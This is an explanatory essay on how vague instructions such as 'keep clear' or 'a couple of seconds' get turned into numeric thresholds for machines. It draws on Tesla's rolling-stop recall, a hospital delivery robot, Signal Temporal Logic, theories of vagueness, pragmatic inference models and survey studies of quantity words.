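# Finding the Numbers Behind Vague Instructions Before a System Is Deployed

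## Vague instructions and the numbers machines need

People give most instructions in words with no exact boundary. A nurse asks a colleague to keep clear of a bed, or a cook says to turn the heat down slightly, and the listener works out roughly how far or how much. A machine acts on a definite distance, time or amount, so someone has to turn the word into a number. Engineers use the term "parameter" for a quantity in a system's specification that must have a value before the system can operate. Finding good values draws on the philosophy of language, requirements engineering (the craft of writing down what a system has to do), robotics and law.

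Tesla's "rolling stop" software is a case where the number later became public. In October 2020 Tesla sent an update to the customers testing its Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. Drivers must stop at a stop sign. The update let the car roll past some of them. Tesla described the function in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a form it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. A car could cross an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph if seven conditions held:

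1. the function was on in the car's profile settings;
2. the car was approaching an all-way stop;
3. it was travelling below 5.6 mph;
4. it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
5. it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction;
6. it had sufficient visibility on the approach;
7. every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

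Tesla set the 5.6 mph limit itself and gave no reason for it in the filing. The figure equals 2.5 metres per second, or 9 kilometres per hour, so perhaps an engineer picked a round number in metric units. In a letter from the U.S. Senate (2022), Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey asked Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, why the company had considered rolling stops, what alternatives it had looked at and who had given final approval. The conditions also involve more numbers than the two Tesla printed. The filing uses the loose words "near", "relevant" and "sufficient", but the software must have applied some definite test for each.

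The rolling-stop function had been on the road for well over a year when the press noticed it. Tesla had added three driving profiles, called Chill, Average and Assertive, in October 2021. In January 2022, The Verge's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ beta has an ‘assertive’ driving mode* (2022) quoted the warning that the car "may perform rolling stops". A few days later, Nedelea (2022) pointed out in *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* that two of the three profiles did so. Tesla met NHTSA twice that month and on 20 January decided to recall 53,822 vehicles through a software update that disabled the function. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with it.

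Some people thought the regulator had made a mistake, including Brad Templeton, who writes about automated driving and attacked the recall in 4brad's *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* (2022). In the discussion below the post, he argued that many countries hardly use stop signs, rely on yield signs and roundabouts, and have better safety records than the United States. But his argument is about what the rule should be, and the rule at those junctions was to stop.

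The 2022 function is gone, but disputes over stopping have continued. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles over four behaviours. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) described one of them as the "perceived duration of the vehicle's static position" at certain stop signs. NHTSA's own notice, which Fortune (2023) reported, more bluntly described this as not coming to a complete stop. Defining a stop therefore required a second number besides speed, the length of time a car must stand still. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but carried out the recall.

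In October 2025, drivers posted videos of Teslas in a new "Mad Max" profile rolling through stop signs, according to EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla's 'Mad Max' FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025). That month NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.88 million Teslas, which its *ODI Resume* (2025) describes as mainly about red lights and wrong-way lanes. In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla to explain how its stop-sign control works. Lambert's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (2026) reports a fatal crash in New Jersey in July 2025 in which Tesla's own data showed that driver assistance was engaged. Police said the car failed to stop, but that may have had nothing to do with a programmed roll.

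### Vagueness, ambiguity and omission

Suppose a hospital buys a robot to carry medicines and linen between wards, and the ward manager tells it, "Keep clear of people, and wait a couple of seconds after someone passes." A new porter could work from that instruction, but it is inadequate for the robot in more than one way.

"Clear" is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the usual definition: a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A robot four metres from a patient is clear of her, but one five centimetres away is not. At 70 centimetres, people may hesitate or disagree. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats borderline cases as doubtful ones that give rise to competing verdicts. This is useful in practice because a researcher can collect verdicts and count them.

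Better measurement settles some doubtful cases. In the philosophers' example, a mother unsure whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index, which may decide the matter. Other cases are ones that no method of inquiry can settle. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had these in mind in 1902 when he attributed vagueness to indeterminacy in the speaker's habits of language rather than to the listener's ignorance. A better sensor will help the robot distinguish 70 centimetres from 71, but it won't help determine whether 70 centimetres counts as clear.

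Fixing the comparison class, the group of things against which people judge a word, does not help enough either. "Tall for an eighteenth-century French man" is narrower than "tall" but still has borderline cases. Similarly, "clear, for a hospital corridor" rules out some distances that would suit a car park but leaves others in doubt.

Vague words also generate the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle that takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. For the robot it runs like this:

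- A robot 400 centimetres from a person is clear of that person.
- If a robot is clear at *n* centimetres, it is also clear at *n* − 1 centimetres.
- Therefore, after 400 applications of the second step, a robot at 0 centimetres is clear.

The first line is true and the conclusion is false, so the second line must fail somewhere. But if it fails, there is a distance at which the robot is clear, and one centimetre less at which it is not. That distance would be a threshold, the value on a scale at which a term starts or stops applying, and hardly anyone believes that the ordinary word "clear" has one to the centimetre. Philosophers disagree about whether the word has a threshold that nobody knows or has none at all, but the robot's software will contain a sharp cut-off either way.

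Ambiguity is a different defect: an expression has two or more distinct meanings, and the listener does not know which one the speaker intended. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) give an example in *ClarifySTL*, a system that questions users about their requirements before formalising them. If one signal exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, another must decrease "for the next 30 seconds". Those 30 seconds might start when the first signal crosses 0.2, or might fall anywhere between seconds 10 and 150. "Rolling stop" was also ambiguous until Tesla's recall filing clarified the term. Streetsblog California (2022) quoted a Tesla fan who supposed that the company meant optional stops, such as when pulling out of a driveway, and not stop signs.

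The difference matters when somebody asks the speaker to clarify. A person who said "child" can explain that she meant "offspring" and not "young person", which reports a meaning the word already had. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Similarly, a ward manager who answers "70 centimetres" is probably making a decision, which philosophers call a precisification, rather than reporting a figure he had in mind all along. Others can ask whether the decision is a good one. One test is how much ordinary usage it preserves. A line drawn within the range of doubtful cases preserves more than a line at five centimetres, which would count clear failures as successes.

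The third defect is omission, where the machine needs a quantity that the instruction never mentions. The manager didn't say how fast the robot may travel or how hard it may brake. Fang and colleagues classify omissions as vagueness, together with words such as "soon" and "later". This is reasonable for their purpose, because in both cases the formula is missing a value that the user has to supply. But anyone trying to find the right value should treat the two separately, because "soon" normally rules out next week, while an instruction that doesn't mention braking gives no evidence about how hard the robot may brake.

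A single clause, such as "wait a couple of seconds after someone passes", can contain all three. It is unclear whether three and a half seconds still counts as "a couple". "After someone passes" might mean after the person draws level with the robot or after they have left its path. The clause also omits how close a passer-by must come before the robot should react.

### The instruction as two formulas

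Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, with explicit numbers for values and durations. Writing the manager's instruction in it shows exactly where the blanks are. The first half becomes

$$G_{[0,T]}\,(\mathit{dist} \ge d)$$

Here *dist* is a signal, meaning a quantity with a value at every moment, and it stands for the distance from the robot to the nearest person. The letter *G* means "always", and the interval beneath it gives the period that "always" covers, from time 0 to time *T*, the end of the robot's shift. The formula therefore requires that at every moment of the shift the nearest person is at least *d* away. The second half becomes

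$$G_{[0,T]}\,(\mathit{passed} \rightarrow G_{[0,\tau]}\,(\mathit{speed} = 0))$$

The signal *passed* is true at the moment someone has just passed and false otherwise. The arrow means "if … then". The inner *G* has its own interval, which starts at that moment and lasts τ (the Greek letter tau) seconds, so the robot's speed must be zero throughout those τ seconds. STL also has an operator *F*, for "eventually", which requires a condition to hold at one or more moments in the interval, whereas *G* requires it to hold at every moment.

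The two blanks are *d* and τ, and small changes in them have large effects. If τ is 2 seconds and someone passes every 1.5 seconds at visiting time, each passer-by restarts the wait before the last wait ends, and the robot never moves. If τ is 1 second, the robot can move for half a second between passers-by. Or suppose *d* is 1.2 metres and the corridor is 2 metres wide. If the robot and a person are each half a metre wide and keep to opposite walls, the gap between them is only 1 metre, so the robot violates the first formula every time it meets someone.

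The notation also reveals gaps in the English instructions. A nurse who walks up to load the robot violates the first formula, though the manager would surely not mind. The second formula requires zero speed from the instant of passing, but a moving robot cannot stop instantly, so the formula needs a third number that nobody mentioned, an allowance for braking.

### How the blanks fill themselves

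The variables *d* and τ still get values if nobody asks the manager about them, because the program cannot run otherwise. A programmer may type 0.5 because it worked in the laboratory. A navigation package may ship with a default clearance that nobody on the project looks at. A language model may pick a plausible figure when translating the manager's sentence into code.

People who write formulas by hand do this too. To introduce STL, Fang and colleagues use a rule for a car's gearbox: over the next 12 seconds, whenever speed exceeds 45 metres per second, engine speed should be below 2,700 revolutions per minute "within four seconds". Their formula is

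$$G_{[0,12]}\,(\mathit{speed} > 45 \rightarrow F_{[1,4]}\,(\mathit{rpm} < 2700))$$

Only the 4 comes from the sentence. The 1 may be harmless, but it means that an engine that drops below the limit after half a second and rises back above it before one second has passed does not satisfy the rule.

Asking the right questions does not guarantee the right formula either. In the paper's example of the two signals, the user explains that the second should decrease by 0.5, for 30 seconds from the first time the other exceeds 0.2. The formula that results is

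$$F_{[10,150]}\,(x_1 > 0.2) \rightarrow G_{[0,30]}\,(x_2 < 0.5)$$

Under the paper's definitions, the "always" on the right starts at the beginning of the run rather than at the crossing, and it requires a level below 0.5 rather than a fall of 0.5. The machine would enforce a different requirement from the one the user described, even though the user answered both questions.

Users can also choose a number without seeing it. When a Tesla driver selected the Average profile, the software applied a limit of 5.6 mph. Later versions of the software made the number even harder to find. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, described a live demonstration in which Musk explained that the new system had no line of code for stopping at stop signs and had learned from videos of human driving. At one junction the car slowed, rolled over the painted line and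 carried on. The system presumably still had some speed at which it would treat a clear junction as safe to cross, but an engineer could no longer read that speed in a file and would have to measure it by watching the car.

Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said during the drive that only 0.5 percent of people stop at stop signs, according to Tesla's data. That statistic also depends on a threshold, since somebody had to decide what speed reading counts as stopped. Musk added that Tesla had trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. The law required a speed of zero, but most drivers kept moving, and Tesla's method had followed the drivers' behaviour until regulators objected.

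A number can come from the speaker, the other people it affects, observed behaviour or the law. The speaker is often the first to ask. For the hospital robot, that is the ward manager, who knows what the deliveries are for but may never have thought about the distance in centimetres. The number also affects patients on crutches and visitors, who gave no instruction and may want more room than the manager would give them. An engineer could instead record how far porters with trolleys keep from patients, or look for a safety standard that sets a minimum distance. Finding out what people mean or want, by asking them, showing them cases or observing them, is called elicitation.

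The remaining source is a guess. Some guesses turn out well, and a hospital may have to start with one. But the next engineer to open the configuration file cannot tell whether 0.7 came from forty interviews or a programmer's hurried guess unless somebody recorded the source.

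## Is there an exact threshold to find?

Suppose the 0.7 in the robot's configuration file did come from forty interviews. Those interviews could have found the right clearance only if the word "clear" has an exact threshold. Philosophers have argued about this kind of question mostly using the examples "tall", "bald" and "heap", and their answers lead to different advice about what to ask the ward manager.

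### Four theories of the boundary

Most philosophers escape the sorites paradox by giving up the premise that one centimetre never makes a difference. Graff (2000), in *Shifting Sands*, points out that they must then say whether some particular centimetre does make the difference. If one does, they must explain why nobody can say which, even with every distance measured. They must also explain why the premise seemed so plausible.

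The British philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that "clear" starts to apply at an exact distance. On this view, called epistemicism, borderline cases are those in which nobody can know whether the word applies. Williamson thinks speakers have inexact knowledge of their own words, much as someone looking at a full stadium has inexact knowledge of how many people are in it. They know that a seven-foot man is tall, but they don't know the minimum height at which a man counts as tall.

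Another British philosopher, Crispin Wright, found this hard to accept for words such as "roughly". If Jones is "roughly six feet tall", the epistemicist has to say that the statement has exact, unknowable limits, but the point of "roughly" seems to be to avoid exact limits. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, side with Wright but report his concession that there must be some maximum distance from six feet beyond which the statement is no longer true, which is much of what the epistemicist claims. Graff objects instead that ignorance explains why nobody can locate the boundary, but not why people also believe, of each particular centimetre, that the boundary is not there. Someone who has lost track of a card in a deck doesn't believe, of each position, that the card is somewhere else.

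Kit Fine's theory, supervaluationism, allows many boundaries. A statement is true if it is true on every admissible way of drawing a precise line, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose the admissible lines for keeping "clear" of a patient in a hospital corridor run from 50 to 90 centimetres. A robot a metre away is then clear and a robot at 30 centimetres is not, while it is neither true nor false that a robot at 70 centimetres is clear. The theory also preserves obvious connections between cases, such as that if one robot is clear, any robot farther from the patient is clear too, because this holds wherever the line is drawn.

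The awkward consequence is that "there is a centimetre at which the robot stops being clear" is true, because every way of drawing the line has such a centimetre, even though it is not true of any particular centimetre. Fine argues that people fail to see that the sorites premise is false because the centimetre that makes this statement true changes as the line moves. Graff replies that this explains at most why people fail to see the premise as false, not why they think it is true. She adds that nobody knows exactly which cases fall in the gap either, so the 50 and the 90 are as hard to locate as Williamson's single boundary.

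Degree theories let truth take any value from 0 to 1. They draw on the fuzzy logic that Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, and the philosopher Nicholas Smith has defended them. Suppose the truth of "the robot is clear" rises evenly from 0 at 40 centimetres to 1 at 100. At 70 centimetres it is 0.5, and each centimetre closer lowers it by only one-sixtieth. Every step of the sorites is almost perfectly true, which may be why people accept it, but the small drops add up, so the conclusion is false. Graff objects that without an account of what a degree of truth is, there's no reason to expect people to mistake "almost perfectly true" for "true". Égré and colleagues partly answer this for the word "around" by showing that a graded meaning can be equivalent to a listener's probabilities, so the degrees can stand for something measurable. But this equivalence also suggests that the probabilities could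 be enough without degrees of truth.

Graff's own theory, usually cited under her later name, Delia Graff Fara, ties the boundary to people's interests. She analyses "expensive" as "costs significantly more than the norm", where the speakers' interests determine which differences are significant. She adds that if two things are alike in the relevant respect, and the likeness is salient, a vague word cannot apply to one and not the other. For example, someone pointing out two suspicious men in an airport, both a little over five foot eleven and almost equal in height, has some freedom to call them both tall or both not tall, but cannot call one tall and the other not.

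The same thing happens when an engineer asks whether 71 centimetres is clear and 70 is not. The question draws attention to how similar the two distances are, so the engineer judges them the same way and the boundary lies somewhere else. If the engineer looks there, it moves again, which is Graff's point that "the boundary can never be where we are looking".

Stanley's *Context, interest relativity and the sorites* (2003) criticised this theory and related ones. On Graff's account, the word keeps its content, but the truth of a statement can change depending on when it is evaluated, so a robot 70 centimetres from a patient could stop being clear of her although neither had moved. Raffman's *How to understand contextualism about vagueness* (2005) defended contextualism, the wider family of theories on which a vague word applies differently in different contexts. One of Graff's examples suggests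 a reply for her own version. Whether some coffee grains are "enough for Smith's purposes" depends on what Smith is trying to do, and that doesn't seem odd. The reply works well for the robot because "clear" seems similar to "enough room". It is less convincing for "tall", which seems to describe the person and not anyone's plans.

### How linguists write the threshold

Linguists can do a lot of work without settling this dispute, because they write the threshold as a variable. In degree semantics an adjective places a thing on a scale and compares it with a standard θ (the Greek letter theta):

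$$[\![\text{tall}]\!]^{\theta}(x) = 1 \iff \mathit{height}(x) \ge \theta$$

The double brackets stand for the meaning of the word, and 1 stands for "true". For "clear", the scale is distance, and θ is the same quantity as the *d* in the robot's STL formula.

Some phrases specify θ themselves. *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention* gives the examples "two meters long", "longer than this knife" and "too long to fit in the rack". "Long" on its own doesn't specify θ, and linguists typically say that context determines it. If the manager had used a more explicit phrase, like "never so close that a bed can't get between you and the patient", an engineer could have found the number with a tape measure.

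Context includes the comparison class, but statistics about the class do not determine the threshold. Graff imagines an accident that kills all the tall basketball players. The average height drops, but the tallest survivor does not automatically become tall for a basketball player, because the standard depends on what is typical of the kind, not on who happens to be alive. The standard for "bald for a man" can also change while the comparison class stays the same. A casting agent looking for someone to play Yul Brynner, who had no hair, may tell an actor that he isn't bald. The next day, she may tell the same actor that he is bald enough to play Mikhail Gorbachev.

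All this concerns relative adjectives, whose standard depends on context. Kennedy and McNally, in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, distinguish these from absolute adjectives, and also distinguish scales with endpoints from scales without them. "Tall" is relative, and heights have no upper end. "Straight" is absolute because its standard is the endpoint of the scale of bending, which is zero. People call slightly bent rods straight, but they will usually admit they were speaking loosely.

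"Stopped" is like "straight", with its endpoint at zero speed. This may be why regulators saw Tesla's 5.6 mph as breaking the rule rather than interpreting it. The robot's instruction contains both kinds of term. While the robot waits, its speed must be zero, and the engineer needs only a tolerance for sensor noise. The clearance has no such endpoint. "Clear" can also be absolute, since a clear corridor is an empty one, but the manager can't have meant that the robot should use only empty corridors.

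### Inferring the threshold and the distance together

Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman proposed a model of how a listener handles an unknown threshold θ. The model belongs to the Rational Speech Act framework, in which speakers and listeners reason about one another. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes the model concisely.

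Suppose a porter watches the robot pass a patient and tells the manager, "It stayed clear of her." The manager knows neither the distance *s* nor the porter's threshold θ. The model starts with an imaginary literal listener, who knows θ and simply rules out the distances at which the utterance *u* would be false:

$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u, \theta) \propto P(s)\,[\![u]\!]^{\theta}(s)$$

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and *P*(*s*) is the probability of each distance before anyone speaks. Next comes a speaker, who prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to the true distance:

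$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s, \theta) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,(\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u, \theta) - C(u))\big)$$

Here *C*(*u*) is the effort of saying *u*, and α sets how strongly the speaker favours the most useful utterance. Finally, the real listener works backwards from what the speaker said to the distance and the threshold at once:

$$P_{L_1}(s, \theta \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid s, \theta)\,P(s)\,P(\theta)$$

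Suppose the distance is 40, 80 or 120 centimetres and the threshold is one of the same three values, all equally likely at the start. The porter can say "clear" or say nothing, α is 1, and there is no penalty for speaking.

- If θ is 40, "clear" is true at every distance and tells the literal listener nothing. The porter is as likely to say it as to keep quiet, so its probability is 1/2 at each distance.
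- If θ is 80, "clear" leaves two distances with probability 1/2 each, against 1/3 for silence. At 80 or 120 centimetres the porter says it with probability (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5.
- If θ is 120, "clear" identifies the distance, and at 120 centimetres the porter says it with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 3/4.

These probabilities add up to 3.45. Dividing each by that sum gives the manager's beliefs after hearing "clear":

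| Threshold | Distance 40 cm | Distance 80 cm | Distance 120 cm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 80 cm | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 120 cm | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Total | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 1 |

(Rounding accounts for the small differences in the totals.) The manager has learned a fair amount about the distance, since the probability of 120 centimetres has risen from 0.33 to 0.54. She has learned much less about what the porter means by "clear".

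The comparison class affects the result through the starting probabilities. Suppose the corridor is narrow and the robot usually passes close to people, so the three distances start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After "clear", these become 0.34, 0.42 and 0.24. The most likely distance is now 80 centimetres, and the probability of the 120-centimetre threshold falls to 0.10.

Using this model to set the robot's clearance would be risky. With equal starting probabilities, raising α from 1 to 4 changes the most likely threshold from 40 centimetres to 80. Nobody on the ward can report a value of α, so a researcher has to estimate it from how people talk. The porter was also describing something that had already happened, while the manager's instruction describes no particular distance, so an engineer has even less to work backwards from.

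Qing and Franke (2014) proposed instead that the range of things the word applies to comes from reasoning about which use of language would work best in the context. A listener then does not need to guess one speaker's hidden threshold.

### "Around" and the uncertain speaker

Lassiter and Goodman's speaker knows the exact height or distance, whereas Égré and colleagues study speakers who are uncertain of the exact value. For example, someone might leave a party certain that there were between 40 and 100 guests and fairly confident that there were close to 70. If she says "between 40 and 100", she is safe but leaves out what she thinks likely. "Between 60 and 80" is more informative but false if 85 people came. "Around 70" conveys her best guess without ruling out 55 or 85.

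In their model, "*x* is around *n*" means that *x* lies within some distance *y* of *n*, and the word leaves *y* open. The listener averages over the possible values of *y*:

$$P(x = k \mid x \text{ is around } n) \propto P(x = k) \sum_{i \ge |n-k|} P(y = i)$$

Values near *n* become more probable because they fall inside more of the possible intervals. Suppose a nurse reports that the robot waited "around two seconds". Assume that the wait was a whole number of seconds from 0 to 4, with all five values equally likely beforehand, and that *y* is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. Two seconds falls inside all three intervals, one and three seconds fall inside two, and zero and four fall inside one. The listener then assigns the values from 0 to 4 probabilities of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. If the nurse had said "between zero and four seconds", all five would have stayed at 1/5.

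They criticize the earlier approach with a mathematical result about the lexical uncertainty model, which is closely related to Lassiter and Goodman's and can accommodate uncertain speakers. In that model, a speaker's choice of words depends only on which values she has ruled out, not on how likely she thinks the others are. A party guest who strongly suspects the number is 70 would therefore talk exactly like one who knows only the same limits. They also simulated their own model with values from 0 to 8. A speaker who had ruled out only 0 and 8 and thought 4 by far the most likely chose "around 4" 66 percent of the time and "between 1 and 7" 27 percent. A speaker who found 1 to 7 equally likely chose "around 4" only 15 percent of the time.

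The result is narrower than it may sound. Égré and colleagues found that the lexical uncertainty model can produce similar behaviour if its speaker cares only about the listener's beliefs about the quantity, at least when the speaker very strongly favours the best message. They also have the literal listener reason about the open parameter, whereas Lassiter and Goodman leave this to the more sophisticated listener. Scontras and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which the simpler arrangement gave interpretations that were too weak, and they treat the choice as an open empirical question.

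In the rival account, *y* does not need a true value, and this is the account's most important feature for anyone looking for a threshold. Communication succeeds if the speaker knows how likely the listener will think each possibility is. Replacing "around two seconds" with a single number or a range therefore loses information about what the speaker thought likely.

The economist Barton Lipman argued that vague language can never do better than precise language between cooperative speakers, but he defined vagueness as using different words for the same observation on different occasions. In *Explaining vague language*, Égré and Spector (2024) object that, by this definition, someone who calls a square a "rectangle" half the time and a "rhombus" the other half would count as vague, though both words are exact and both apply. So if an interviewee calls the same 70 centimetres "clear" on Monday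 and "near" on Tuesday, the interviewer hasn't yet shown that either word is vague.

### What the speaker has in mind

Someone who knows exactly what she wants can still give a vague instruction. In *Position*, a paper about natural language and programming, Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) place instructions on a "ladder of specification". The ladder starts with overspecification, which includes redundant detail, and then full specification, which states every relevant detail, as program code does. In pragmatic underspecification, the third level, the speaker leaves the listener to infer part of the message. In indifference, the last level, several outcomes would suit the speaker equally well.

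The manager's "couple of seconds" could belong to either of the last two. If it is a case of pragmatic underspecification, she may be in any of three situations:

- She has a clear intention, perhaps the two-second pause of the ward's previous robot.
- She has latent preferences. She thinks she doesn't mind, then watches a trial and finds that a one-second pause alarms her.
- She is delegating. She trusts the engineer to pick a sensible wait and would still object to a bad one.
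A wrong guess is a failure in all three. If she is indifferent instead, any wait from one to four seconds would do. Wagner and colleagues define the acceptable outputs as

$$[\![T]\!] = \{\, y \in M : c(y) = 1 \text{ for every } c \in C_{\text{exp}} \cup C_{\text{imp}} \,\}$$

where *M* contains all possible outputs, *C*<sub>exp</sub> the constraints the speaker stated, and *C*<sub>imp</sub> those she intended but left out. If the manager silently assumes that the robot will never block the ward door, a wait that blocks it is wrong even though she didn't mention the door.

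The definition fits clear intentions and indifference well. It fits vagueness less well, because each constraint is either satisfied or not, so the set of acceptable waits has an exact boundary. An indifferent manager may accept any wait from one to four seconds and still have no answer about 4.3. Latent preferences are also hard to fit, because the framework starts from an output the user already envisions, whereas this manager has nothing definite in mind until she sees the robot move.

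### What questioning can achieve

The four theories imply different targets for an interview. If Williamson is right, an exact number exists but no interview will reveal it, so it is sensible to keep a margin inside the distances that everyone knows to be clear. On Fine's theory, the interviewer should estimate the range where the line could fall, because anything beyond its upper end is clear wherever the line falls. A degree theorist would want a curve showing how fully the term applies at each value. The closest measurable equivalent is a response curve, which gives the probability that a person says the term applies at each value, and somebody must still choose a cutoff. Graff's theory suggests asking about purposes before distances. It also predicts that people's verdicts will change during questioning, so the order of the questions matters.

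These differences hardly matter when there is plenty of space, since all four theories allow a generous clearance, but they do matter when keeping that clearance has a drawback. In a corridor two metres wide, a nurse walking beside a patient may leave the robot half a metre to pass. If the doubtful range runs from 50 to 90 centimetres, a robot that keeps 90 centimetres away has to back up, while one that keeps 50 can just get past. None of the four theories settles which is better, so someone has to weigh late medicines against patients' unease.

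An exact threshold can be found in some cases. The manager may have a definite intention, which an engineer can learn by asking. The term may be absolute, like "stopped". Or the purpose may be exact even though the word is not. In Graff's example, one grain couldn't matter when Smith is making a cup of coffee, but it could when Smith is using coffee grains to tip a finely calibrated balance. The ward has purposes of the second kind, such as leaving room for a bed of known width. An engineer should look for these first, because the resulting number depends on the width of the bed and not on anyone's sense of "clear".

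When asked for a number, the manager will usually have to make one up, and a slightly different question might have produced 60 centimetres instead of 70. She can still stand by her number afterwards, even though it is arbitrary, as Graff's example of a school basketball league illustrates. A teacher splits her class by height into an A league and a B league, although the heights form a nearly smooth curve. The teacher can then truly say that the tall students are in the A league, and this would have been just as true if she had drawn the line at a slightly different height.

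Suppose the shortest A-league child stands next to the tallest B-league child, who is a few millimetres shorter. Under Graff's constraint, the teacher can no longer say that one is tall and the other isn't, yet both children stay in their leagues because the teacher assigned them and the class needs two teams. The manager's choice of 70 centimetres can bind her in the same way. If the robot passes someone at 72, she cannot complain that it disobeyed, and a colleague who points out that 69 would also have been clear has given no reason to change the setting.

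This authority holds only if the number falls within the range of doubtful cases, and it is weak if the engineer suggested the number and she just agreed. A fair test is to have her watch the robot pass people at 50 and at 90, then see whether she keeps to 70. If she would approve any of the three, she was delegating or indifferent, and the record should show that the engineer chose the number.

A number that passes this test still depends on the purpose she had in mind, just as the casting agent's standard for "bald" depended on the part. If the hospital later has the robot carry oxygen cylinders through the same corridor, the engineer has to ask her again.

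## The numbers people and language models give to vague words

The ward manager can keep to her figure of 70 centimetres, but a nurse or visitor who hears the same instruction will have their own expectations. Researchers have measured what people expect from several phrases similar to hers. In most of the studies, participants judge how well a vague phrase fits a definite quantity. Their answers show where the doubtful range lies without anyone having to name a threshold.

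### "A couple" and "a few"

The closest measurement of "a couple" comes from Pogue (2013), in *What makes a few more than a lot*, a psychology thesis. Pogue recruited 78 native English speakers online and showed them pairs of sentences. One sentence gave a number ("Jason has 50 friends on Facebook") and the other put a vague phrase in its place ("Jason has a lot of friends on Facebook"). Participants rated the second sentence as a description of the first, from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable). Some of the average ratings were:

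| Phrase | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A couple" of smartphones | 4.82 | 3.24 | 2.55 | 2.32 | 1.55 |
| "A couple" of Facebook friends | 4.84 | 3.50 | 3.13 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| "A few" smartphones | 3.31 | 4.38 | not asked | 3.85 | 2.28 |
| "A few" Facebook friends | 3.67 | 4.44 | not asked | 4.56 | 3.74 |

Two clearly counts as "a couple". Three scored slightly above the midpoint of the scale, but the difference was statistically reliable only for pennies in a jar, one of the five things tested. If the ward's staff use the phrase as these participants did, a two-second wait fits it, three seconds is borderline and five is hard to defend. But Pogue asked about countable objects, and people may use "a couple of seconds" more loosely, since hardly anyone times a pause.

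"A few" depends much more on what the speaker is counting. It was acceptable for ten Facebook friends but not for ten smartphones. Earlier, in *Why is A Few Sometimes A Lot?*, Pogue, Jalabi and Le Corre (2012) asked small groups of students for numbers directly. On average, the students gave about 76 for "a few" friends on Facebook and about four for "a few" trips to the mall in a semester.

The typical quantity seems to be part of how people understand "a few", as it is for "tall". Another possible explanation is that "a few" always means three to five, and listeners politely stretch it when three to five would be absurd. The students' answers count against this, because they rated three to five trips to the gym as quite plausible (4.28 out of 5) yet took "a few" trips to mean about eight.

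Pogue's thesis also tested this with made-up objects. Thirty-two people saw pictures of three owners of "glicks" or similar objects, and then heard that a fourth person had "a few". They chose between two cards showing quantities and a third card lying face down. When the three owners had only three or five each, people chose the face-down card 78 percent of the time, because both visible quantities were too big. When the owners had 30 or 40 each, people chose it only 25 percent of the time and most accepted the smaller visible quantity of five or ten, so three examples were enough to change the meaning of the phrase. Pogue acknowledges that the three owners always had identical collections, so participants may have thought that a fourth owner with only four glicks was impossible.

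The numbers people give to some vague phrases don't change with context. Participants accepted 40 as "dozens" and rejected 20, whatever the objects were. An engineer therefore needs to know how long people usually wait in that corridor to interpret "a few seconds", but needs less local knowledge to interpret "a couple of seconds".

### "About" and other hedges

When engineers press for a number, people often answer with a hedge such as "about two seconds". Ferson, O'Rawe and colleagues (2015), in *Natural language of uncertainty*, measured how wide a range such answers suggest. They took factual sentences from a trivia website and changed the numbers and hedges at random. Online workers then gave the smallest and largest values that a phrase such as "roughly 25%" could stand for. After cleaning, the data contained 6,038 ranges for 15 hedges and for numbers with no hedge.

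They fitted a separate equation to each hedge. For "about", when the number does not end in a five, it is

$$\log_{10}(\text{width}) = -0.2085 + 0.4285\,z + 0.2807\,r + 0.0147\,zr$$

Here *z* is the base-10 logarithm of the number, and *r* is its roundness, which for a whole number is how many zeros it ends in. For "about 10", *z* and *r* are both 1, so the right-hand side is 0.515 and the width is 3.3. If the range is symmetric, it runs from roughly 8.4 to 11.6. "About 12" has a width of only 1.8 because 12 is less round than 10, even though it is larger.

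For "about 2", the predicted width is 0.83, so "about two seconds" would run from 1.6 to 2.4 seconds. The ranges people gave for "about" typically differed from the predicted width by a factor of 3.8 in either direction, so one listener might allow a range 0.2 seconds wide and another a range more than three seconds wide. The sentences also reported facts, and people may allow a machine more or less latitude than they allow a historian.

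"About", "around", "approximately" and "roughly" gave almost identical results. Leaving the hedge out made a very large difference, since 94 percent of the ranges for a bare number had no width. Most of the workers did not read "2300" as scientists usually do, as a rounded value that could be anything from 2250 to 2350. Even for "about 2300", nearly half of the ranges would be narrower than those 100 units. If an engineer writes "2 seconds" in the robot's specification, later readers will probably take it as exact, even if the manager would have accepted 2.4.

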